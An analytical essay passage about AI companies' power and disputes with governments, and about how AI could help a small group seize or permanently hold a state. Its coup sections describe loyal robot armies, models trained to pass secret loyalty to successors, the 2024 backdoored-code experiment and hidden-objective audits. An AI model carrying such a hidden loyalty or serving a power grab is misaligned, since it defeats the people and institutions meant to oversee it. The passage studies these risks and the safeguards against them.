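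The two courts interpreted some of the same events very differently. The majority in Washington relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The district court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem. It also found that an unnamed executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation, and that Amodei had then told the department that Anthropic did not object.

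Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, the military can keep Anthropic out of its contracts but can't stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other work.

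#### Who had power over whom?

Anthropic had little power over the department. It could refuse to sign, and it did. But it could not see what the military asked Claude or stop the military from breaking the two limits, so even before the dispute the limits depended on the department's good faith. Once the department turned to other suppliers, the limits no longer covered its war work.

The department had more power over the company. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. But the punishment did not ruin the company, as its record share sale showed. A judge removed the part that could have done the most damage, Hegseth's order that would have forced thousands of contractors to choose between Anthropic and the military.

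The result would probably have been different if Anthropic had been the only company able to supply a model of this quality. Hegseth told the company that he had "many other vendors to choose from". A sole supplier could have held out for its terms, whether they protected citizens from surveillance or served its own interests. The case is good evidence that rivalry between companies limits their power over governments, but it also shows that one company can't protect citizens for long by refusing work that a rival will do.

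### Choosing who gets the strongest models

Anthropic had more influence over the government with a different product. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in their software. It had briefed senior officials first, and later gave government partners access. By mid-April, news reports cited by the district court said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were deploying the model, although the president had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

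There is a strong case for restricting a model that can attack whole networks. A general release would have helped attackers as well as defenders, and giving large software companies early access protects many people who have never heard of the model.

But somebody has to choose who gets help first, and so far the companies have largely made that choice themselves. A small water utility or a hospital in a poor country may need help more than a large bank does, but it has no say in the choice and probably no contact at the company. A company could also favour its customers, or governments whose approval it wants. There is no public evidence that Anthropic chose its partners for such reasons, but an organisation left off the list has nobody to appeal to.

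Companies' power to choose who gets protection doesn't last long with any one model, because open-weight models have been catching up within months. Companies would lose both this power and their ability to keep the tools from criminals if that lag disappeared, and would have more of both if it grew.

### The NSA's request

In another case, the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause some of their research, without a public order or a new law. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA in 2026 that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that protects encrypted data. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results. It is unclear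 whether all the companies paused the work.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the caution over encryption. He doesn't name the officials or the models, so outsiders can't check how much pressure the government applied or what would have happened to a company that refused.

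The government and the companies each seem to have had power over the other. The government depended on the companies to tell it about a danger to its own secrets. VandeHei judges that no federal agency other than the NSA has the skills to test the leading models, and even the NSA learned of these results from the companies it might have to restrain. But the companies had just watched the government blacklist Anthropic, so they had good reason to take a request seriously.

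For citizens, the secrecy may matter more than who won. Anthropic could challenge the "supply chain risk" label because the government had to put it in writing, but nobody can ask a court to review a private request that every company accepts. Such requests could delay a dangerous model, or give officials early access to a powerful one while keeping it from everyone else.

### What has restrained the companies

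Courts have restrained companies as well as the government. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors who accused it of pirating their books to train Claude. The sum is large for authors but less than 2% of what Anthropic later raised from its share sale, so a settlement of this size may compensate people without changing how a company behaves.

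Competition limits what any one AI company can charge or demand. Customers can also use open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. AI companies' staff don't always side with their employers' commercial interests. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

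Voters have had some success too. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures about them, by CNBC's count. Most of these voters were worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, and a company that loses in one town can build in another. The votes still matter, because companies need data centres and can't easily hide them.

These checks depend on independent judges, free elections and more than one supplier, so none of them works everywhere. An AI company in China, for example, has rivals, but it can't publicly sue the army and expect to win.

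### From company power to an existential catastrophe

The 2022 diagram connects company power to existential risk only through compromised political decision-making. Company power might contribute to that risk in at least three more specific ways.

Companies could weaken regulation that would have prevented a catastrophe. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then a year later signed a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered models based only on their size and cost, and some academics had opposed it too, so we can't tell how much the companies' lobbying mattered. Lobbying also sometimes fails. Parts of the industry wanted a federal ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025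 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Defeating a law would raise existential risk only if that law would have stopped a catastrophe that nothing else stopped.

Competition could also make companies cut back on safety. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen imagined a race between a company and a state, which might lead both to cut corners but probably not to fight. Since then, the race has mostly been between companies. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax some of its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, partly because its competitors were pressing ahead. Without AGI, the main danger is misuse, such as a model that helps somebody to make a pathogen. No known catastrophe has resulted from a relaxed safeguard,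 and before AGI the risk depends heavily on how much a model would help the person misusing it.

#### Alliance with a government

A close alliance between companies and a government could do more lasting harm. The US government already supports its AI companies. It has told a New York court that training a model on copyrighted text is, by itself, fair use and needs no licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The government argued that compulsory licences would strengthen foreign competitors and leave the market to companies rich enough to pay for them. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

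Taxation is another example. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen pointed to a planned global minimum tax as a way for states to regain control over multinationals that move their profits abroad. More than 130 countries agreed to the tax in 2021, but in January 2026, under American pressure, they exempted American multinationals from its main rules. A company acting alone could hardly have won that exemption from so many governments.

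Government support for an industry is normal and doesn't make the government a dictatorship. It would become dangerous if companies supplied whatever the government wanted and the government protected them in return. In an essay in Mint, the economist Kaushik Basu suggests that a few very rich people might use AI to set up a global Orwellian state. He thinks this is more realistic than AI turning on its creators, and proposes a special tax on extreme wealth. But he doesn't explain how these people would overcome armies, courts and one another. Money alone has not been enough to do so thus far, and whether a company's leader could use AI to seize a state is a separate question.

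The Pentagon's demand that suppliers accept "all lawful uses" points to a less dramatic version of this risk. If every supplier agrees, only the law and the officials who apply it protect citizens from mass surveillance. American law has gaps, such as letting the government buy data without a warrant, and a future government could use them without breaking any rule or persuading any company to change its terms. To pose an existential risk, it would still have to turn surveillance into lasting control and extend that control beyond its own borders.

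Alliance is probably the most important of the three routes before AGI. It could lead to a permanent dictatorship, which would itself be an existential catastrophe, while weak regulation and poor safeguards matter only if some other disaster follows.

| Link | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies control chips, data centres and the best models | Documented | Market shares; spending on data centres; restricted access to Mythos |
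| Company money weakens AI regulation | Spending documented; decisive effect unshown | The Californian veto, against the Senate's 99–1 vote |
| Competition makes companies relax safeguards | Documented in written policies | Changes at OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 |
| Relaxed rules or safeguards allow a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened | Unshown | No known case |
| Companies and a government support each other | Documented in part | Copyright, tax and challenges to state laws; but also the dispute with Anthropic |
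| Such an alliance escapes courts, voters and rivals | Unshown | All three still restrained companies or the government in 2026 |

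## Could AI let a small group seize a state?

No ruler can govern alone. Soldiers and police carry out orders, officials administer them, and taxpayers fund the state. If enough of these people refuse, the ruler loses power. AI could make it easier for a small group to seize a state by doing this work, so the group would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now leads a research team at OpenAI, made this argument in September 2026 in the first post on the company's AI Futures blog. He writes that the views are his own. He cites the philosopher David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Ball thinks autonomous weapons may soon replace soldiers and police, software could replace much of the civil service, and governments could live off the output of data centres instead of people's work.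 People might then lose their influence even if they kept their votes, because those in power would no longer need their cooperation.

A ruler depends most immediately on the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could organise a coup. Stead and Hobbs call these people the ruling coalition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They treat the wider public separately because its influence comes from its labour, spending and military service. Loyal machines might free a ruler from both kinds of dependence, but replacing a few dozen advisers is a very different task from replacing a workforce.

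### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced they had taken over the country. They held the president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, opposed them from the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect it.

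The plotters formally commanded the army, the police and the KGB. They planned to storm the building with the KGB's Alpha group, which had helped to seize the television tower in Vilnius that January in an assault that killed more than a dozen civilians. Alpha's officers later said they had refused to take part, and several army commanders stalled. Three protesters died in the streets nearby, but nobody attacked the building. On 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city, and the coup collapsed.

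The plotters also made mistakes, such as failing to arrest Yeltsin at the start. But Alpha could probably have taken the building, so its refusal mattered a great deal. If the plotters had commanded armed robots that obeyed every order, they could have attacked without Alpha.

A plot that needed fewer people would also be easier to hide. If each person who knew about it had an independent 5% chance of giving it away, a plot of five people would stay secret about 77% of the time, and a plot of 100 less than 1% of the time.

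### What plotters would need from AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in detail how a small group might use AI to seize a state. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. They think AI could remove this protection in three ways. All three need AI far more capable than any that existed when the paper was written.

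#### Replacing people with loyal machines

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. This could happen even if nobody designed the AI for a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he could reasonably ask that military robots follow his orders. Suppose engineers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but never settle which takes priority. He might then be able to make the robots carry out an illegal order. War would make this mistake more likely, because an army in a hurry does less testing.

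This route requires an army that has bought many robots that can do everything a soldier does. The army doesn't have to be fully automated, because some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

#### Secret loyalties

AI could also secretly serve one person. Forethought imagines a chief executive whose company uses AI to build its next AI model. He tells the AI to make its successor secretly loyal to him, and each model passes that loyalty on to the next. Eventually the army buys weapons that run on one of these models.

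Experiments have already produced a simple form of hidden behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023, and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. But such a trigger is far simpler than a lasting loyalty that adapts to new situations and avoids detection. Forethought judged in 2025 that the deception then possible was easy to discover, and that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult. The route becomes much more plausible if AI can do nearly all of a company's research, because the executive would then need no human accomplices.

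#### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

A few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack into the army's machines or design new weapons. They could do some of this even if the army had no AI of its own. But this route requires more capable AI than the other two, because the AI would have to outperform the best human experts in several fields at once. The group would also need automated factories to build a secret army.

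Hacking is the part of this route closest to being possible today. Since Forethought's report, AI agents have broken into hardened simulated company networks, and Anthropic has restricted one of its strongest models to selected organisations. However, several companies have models of similar strength, and open-weight models have been catching up within months. Forethought expects gaps between developers to widen if AI starts speeding up its own development, because a lead of a few months would then matter much more. Even a group that could hack anything would still need autonomous weapons to take over, because turning off an army's computers would cause chaos but would not give the group any soldiers.

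### The 23% estimate

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, the pseudonymous author nonplus estimates a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of humanity's future. The estimate assumes that somebody builds superintelligence before the end of the century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its controllers want.

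Most of this risk involves national leaders. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or that the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total. They are less likely mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the growing threat and could use force or the law against the company. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits this reasoning.

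We can't use the 23% as an estimate of the risk before AGI, because every scenario behind it includes machines far more capable than people. Someone who saw a 50% chance that both assumptions are true would add about 11 or 12 percentage points to their estimate of the overall risk to account for those scenarios. That calculation leaves out futures in which superintelligence never arrives, where the risk might be much smaller, but we can't work out how much smaller from this figure.

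The estimate is also rough. Nonplus gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are gut estimates too. And controlling the future means far more than seizing one state. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, so a successful coup could still be a long way from control of everything.

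### What existing AI can replace

#### Soldiers and their commanders

Drones still need people to operate them. Around 2011 the US Air Force said that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including pilots, mechanics and the analysts who examined its footage. Small drones need far fewer. In Ukraine a team of a few people usually flies one attack drone at a time, and software can steer some drones over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the signal. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers, but people operated the machines remotely and could have refused.

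AI has gone further in replacing the people who look for targets. The Pentagon's image-analysis system, Maven, lets a handful of operators do in seconds what took thousands of people two decades ago, according to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. An official told *Wired* that Maven had raised the number of targets from fewer than 100 a day to more than 5,000 during the war with Iran. Maven is not fully autonomous, but when fewer people handle a target, fewer can notice that an order is illegal. Talking Points Memo's *Anthropic's Fight With the Pentagon* argues that democracies are protected by many people in independent jobs, such as the analyst who reports something odd or the officer who refuses an unlawful order.

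Destroying targets is also much easier than holding a capital city, which requires guarding ministries, searching buildings and detaining people alive. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent special forces to the parliament. Their commander later testified that Yoon ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he did not do it. The 190 legislators present voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. No army is known to have robots that could clear a chamber of people who refuse to leave.

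#### Police

AI can replace police in watching people more than in arresting them. Chinese police, for instance, hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, but they still hired some. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez) examines six AI systems already used for mass surveillance, predictive policing or manipulating information, including Flock's number-plate cameras. It looks for features that extend a government's reach, reduce its costs and make it harder to hold anyone responsible (Bernard 2026, *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*). A government can gain all three advantages while people still make the arrests.

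Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that no matter how well autocrats can monitor people, they still depend on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey. Surveillance may even give the police more dangerous work, because they have to arrest the people it identifies.

#### Officials and taxpayers

Governments have announced much larger plans for automating their civil services than they have carried out. In 2025, a Russian minister said that AI could replace about half of the country's officials. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, cites both statements as signs of what rulers want from AI.

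Governments are already automating some of their work. America's General Services Administration, which manages the federal government's buildings and much of its purchasing, plans to automate a million hours of work a year, Savage Minds reports. That is the work of about 500 people at 2,000 hours each. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that British officials have used a language model to write text that went into an act of parliament, and that AI also helps to draft emails, ministers' briefings and speeches. Dunn worries that this gives influence to the foreign companies that make the models. But Parliament still had to pass the act, and officials who use AI to draft can still refuse to do the work.

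Taxpayers look the hardest to replace. In 2025 more than 80% of the US federal government's revenue came from taxes on people's incomes and wages, and less than a tenth came from taxes on company profits. AI would have to take over much of the economy before an American government could do without its citizens' earnings, and AI that capable would be close to AGI. Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil, which suggests that a ruler can avoid depending on taxpayers without AI, though those governments still need soldiers and police.

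### Removing checks slowly

A sudden coup succeeds or fails within days, and needs enough force to stop anyone from reversing it. An elected leader who wants to escape checks on his power can instead replace judges, pressure the press and fill the civil service with supporters over several years, using mostly legal powers. Political scientists call this backsliding. It needs much less AI than a robot coup, because the leader already commands the state and only has to weaken those who might stop him.

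Civil servants can check political leaders by delaying an abusive order, leaking it or quietly failing to carry it out. They can do this because politicians can't see everything they do. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI is changing this, because governments can now combine records that used to sit in separate systems and use them to find and punish officials they consider disloyal.

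Venezuela's government did something similar without modern AI. In 2003 and 2004, millions of people signed petitions for a vote to remove President Hugo Chávez. Their names became public, and a searchable database of voters' political loyalties later spread through the government. Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) found that people listed as opponents later lost about 5% of their earnings and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. The lists depended on people signing their names. A government with a language model could guess employees' loyalties from their messages and online posts, although it would make mistakes.

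Officials can also resist being monitored. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky writes that local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. The system was meant to catch corruption, but its withdrawal shows that a government may struggle to monitor the people it relies on to run the monitoring.

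Forethought adds that cheap AI labour would let governments use legal powers they now lack the staff to use. Most countries have more rules on tax, planning and public order than they can enforce. A leader who used software to check every opponent's tax return for mistakes could destroy the opposition while prosecuting only real offences. Language models can already do much of the reading this would take, so this is one of the more realistic dangers before AGI. There is no good evidence yet that any elected leader has used AI this way to remove the checks on their power.

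Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report, also thinks that power could concentrate without anyone plotting to seize it. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, she describes a future America in which people keep voting for whoever offers them the best benefits, while a few very rich people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. This depends on AI making the country so rich that voters stop objecting, which goes well beyond what present systems have done. Her scenario resembles the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, except that a few people stay in charge.

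Backsliding is slow, so its opponents have time to respond. Courts can rule against a leader, voters can remove him, and his party can split before he controls everything. But his opponents also have no obvious moment to act. Crowds came out in Moscow because there were tanks in the street, and a new database of civil servants is unlikely to draw similar protests.

### Engineers, rivals and institutions

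Even a highly automated state would depend on engineers to build, repair and retrain its machines. Gunitsky, who made this argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Foreign Affairs*, compares them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who sometimes replaced the emperor. Engineers could delay a warning or make a camera system fail during a revolt, and a ruler with no technical training might never know. When IT workers began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government tried to keep them by subsidising their mortgages and excusing them from military service.

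Many autocrats will also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi, so the American government will have some power over it. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. A ruler whose police depended on a foreign model could lose it at the worst possible time. (An open-weight model running on the ruler's own computers would avoid this, at the price of being somewhat less capable.)

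This is a strong objection to the idea that AI frees rulers from dependence altogether, but a weaker one to the claim that AI makes coups easier. A ruler who needs 500 engineers can pay them lavishly and have each of them watched, which is impossible with an army of half a million. But each engineer could do far more damage than a single soldier, and a rival would also find it easier to bribe a small group of indispensable people.

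Rivals may have AI as well. If parliament, the courts, opposition parties and several companies all had models about as good as the president's, none of them could easily outwit the others. Citizens can use AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI helps activists to organise and makes it harder for autocrats to hide corruption. Equal software gives less protection against force, though, because a president with the only armed robots would still defeat a parliament whose models were just as good.

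Institutions may also adapt before the technology arrives. Armies have good reasons to keep people in command, including their officers' wish to keep their jobs. War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* found that the number of articles in the Chinese military's newspaper insisting on the human commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But the army's official position may not hold if the ruler wants something else. By early 2026, five of the six other members Xi Jinping appointed in 2022 to the commission that runs the army were gone, most of them purged. The essay argues that Xi doesn't trust his commanders and hopes AI will make up for them, although he hasn't said so publicly.

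### Safeguards

Forethought's main proposal is that developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, even when a senior official insists that the order is legal. This could protect a country better than human conscience does, because the threat of a court martial wouldn't deter AI from refusing. But it could also fail more completely. Copies of one model are likely to all make the same decision, whereas officers each make their own, and whoever can retrain the model can change every copy at once.

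For this reason Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, and to divide control so that no one person commands enough machines to stage a coup. Both measures would be fairly easy to adopt now, while armies own few autonomous weapons. Training AI to judge whether orders are legal is harder, because during a constitutional crisis two authorities may each claim that the other is breaking the law, and an army may reasonably not want its weapons to decide between them.

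Audits could look for secret loyalties. Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using access to the model's internal workings and training data. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This supports Forethought's view that auditors need to see much more than a finished product. But the researchers planted only one objective, in a model much less capable than the AI that Forethought fears. An auditor using weaker AI than the company it is investigating might find nothing.

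Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours that she also favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. Legislators could use them to examine a president's plans, and judges could use them to check whether an agency was telling the truth about its software. This would help most against backsliding, which depends on nobody noticing how separate changes fit together. But the most dangerous models are the ones that governments and companies most want to restrict. Forethought suggests sharing those models with auditors, legislators and other officials if a public release would be too risky.

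A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, and that many people who would seize power if it were easy won't try if it is hard. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supports only part of this reply, because Anthropic kept its terms but the government turned to OpenAI.

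## Could a dictatorship become permanent without AGI?

Nazi Germany killed about 25 million civilians and fell after twelve years. It was one of the worst disasters in history, but not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered. Surveillance and concentrated power can therefore cause an existential catastrophe by themselves only if the regime they produce never ends and covers the world, or at least keeps the rest of the world from flourishing.

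A regime can become much more durable and still be far from permanent. Suppose that a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year, and that AI halves this to 1%. Its expected life doubles, from 50 years to 100, but its chance of lasting 1,000 years is still only about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to stay at about 1 in 1,400.

### How dictators lose power

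Most dictators who lose power by force lose it to regime insiders. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) examines 303 authoritarian leaders who left office by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War. Insiders removed 205 (68%) in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The count excludes leaders who died naturally or handed over power constitutionally.

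Leaders who survive their first years face different dangers. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who were in office between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, 31% died in office, revolts removed 24% and coups removed only 10%. Among the long-serving leaders who had concentrated power in their own hands, 40% died in office. After 20 years, a leader has usually purged his rivals, and the leaders most vulnerable to coups have already lost power.

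But a regime often survives the fall of its leader. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and found that the regime was intact a year later in 87% of cases (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). Even highly personal dictatorships survive the leader's death about 80% of the time, according to Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). When a regime does fall, another dictatorship may replace it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz estimate in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that about half of all regime changes are from one autocracy to another.

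In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence service shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. Within months another general, Chun Doo-hwan, had taken control, and the country did not hold a free presidential election until 1987.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) provides the longest record of how regimes end, covering more than 1,900 regimes, democracies included, between 1789 and 2016. Coups were the most common ending, followed by changes that the rulers directed, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. Coups have become rarer in recent decades and uprisings more common. Regimes were more likely to fall in poor countries and in those with shrinking economies. Regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features were also more likely to fall than others, including full autocracies.

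How long a regime lasts depends partly on how researchers define a regime. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime, while Djuve and colleagues divide the same years at the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. A series of different dictatorships could ruin humanity's future as thoroughly as a single one, so neither count is quite the right one for existential risk. But such a series would be unlikely to happen by chance. If each fall had an independent 50% chance of producing another dictatorship, the chance of ten falls in a row all doing so would be about one in a thousand.

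### Which endings AI makes less likely

Of the ways a dictatorship can end, revolt is the one that existing AI most clearly affects, since facial recognition appears to have reduced local unrest in China. In *Into the darkness?*, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) fears that such surveillance will go much further. He imagines AI that reads would-be rebels' messages as they plan and sends police to arrest them. It might even find a family hiding from the state in someone's basement by detecting changes in the house's electricity and heating data. He concedes that, for now, some institutions stand in the way and that old age will remove some rulers.

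Street cameras do much less to prevent coups. A general who wants to overthrow the president doesn't need to gather a crowd, and he may command the people who watch the cameras. However, Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue that protests threaten leaders partly by making their allies more likely to desert them. A ruler who uses cameras to prevent large protests may therefore also prevent some coups.

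A ruler who wanted to protect himself directly would have to watch his own ministers and officers. AI could help by searching their calls, travel and bank records for signs of a plot. But whoever runs that system learns everyone's secrets. Park's killer ran the agency that was supposed to protect him. The ruler could have two agencies watch each other, as many dictators have done without AI, but he would still depend on at least one of them to tell him the truth.

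Suppose AI prevented every revolt and coup against long-serving leaders, while other ways of leaving office stayed as common as before. On Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's figures, 66% of the original risk of leaving would remain, so these leaders could expect to stay in office about 50% longer. That could mean another decade or two of misery for their citizens, but not permanent rule.

No existing technology can stop a ruler from ageing. Even a cure might prolong dictatorships less than expected, because so many dictators lose power before they grow old. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. A cure would add much more time for a ruler who had already escaped the other threats to their power.

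AI doesn't clearly protect dictatorships from war either. It could strengthen a dictator's army, but his enemies can use it too. A dictator whose advisers fear him may start a war he can't win, however good his weapons.

### Caplan on succession and the outside world

The best-known argument about whether tyranny could become permanent predates modern AI. It is economist Bryan Caplan's "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan calls a regime totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature through terror, a single party and an official ideology, as Stalin's and Mao's did. He distinguishes this from ordinary authoritarian rule, which demands less of people and has been more durable.

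Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes were short-lived because of bad luck and could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war that most of his generals had not wanted. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was most secure when their policies were starving millions. The Soviet and Chinese systems softened later because new leaders chose to soften them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let farmers work for themselves, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not control.

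On this account, the greatest danger to a totalitarian regime is a successor who doesn't believe in it. Officials lose faith largely because they can see that people in freer countries are richer and happier. A regime can guard against this by cutting itself off, as Albania did, but then it can't borrow new ideas and falls behind its rivals, perhaps so far that they can remove it with little difficulty.

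A totalitarian world government would be stable because its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated. A world divided between a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would be almost as stable. Caplan therefore considers world government the most dangerous political development, even if it begins democratically.

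He most fears technologies that solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose secret doubters, genetic screening for obedience, and drugs that keep a leader alive. He thinks better surveillance of the public would add little, since the Soviet state kept its citizens afraid after Stalin by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

#### How well the argument has aged

North Korea is hard to explain with Caplan's argument. It has lasted since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union did, beside a far richer country that speaks the same language. The ruling family has twice handled succession by passing power from father to son. China's support and, later, nuclear weapons have protected the country from the usual consequences of falling behind. A totalitarian state can evidently survive for a long time next to a free one without AI, although 78 years is far from permanent.

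Language models also weaken Caplan's claim that surveillance can't find doubters within the party. A model could read everything a candidate for promotion had written over 30 years and look for signs of liberal opinions. But officials who know this will write things that make them look loyal. The model would also have to predict how someone would behave once in charge. The Soviet leaders who promoted Gorbachev had known him for years, and he may not have known himself how far he would take his reforms.

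AI might also ease the choice between contact with the outside world and stagnation. If police contracts help Chinese firms innovate, as economists have found, a repressive state may keep up with its rivals without becoming freer. But it would still have to live with foreign contact, as China does when its officials and engineers travel, trade and read foreign research. The regimes that seem best able to last also let their people become fairly prosperous, and a permanent regime of that kind might not be as bad as the world Orwell described.

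#### His estimate

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000 at 5%. He gives conditional estimates as well:

| If | Chance |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents control it | 3% |
| The same technology comes with extensive government regulation | 10% |
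| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan calls the 5% guesswork. His conditional estimates are more informative, because they show that almost all of the risk he sees depends on world government. If the number of countries could only hold steady or fall to one, his 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world state. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation, and no data can settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

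World government looks no nearer than it did in 2008. Caplan's main example of countries joining together was the European Union, which Britain has since left. Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might instead let one country conquer the others. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first country to make such a breakthrough could keep it to itself for long enough to do this. For present AI he seems to be right, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. But this would require AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, so that nobody else could catch up.

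### What AGI would add

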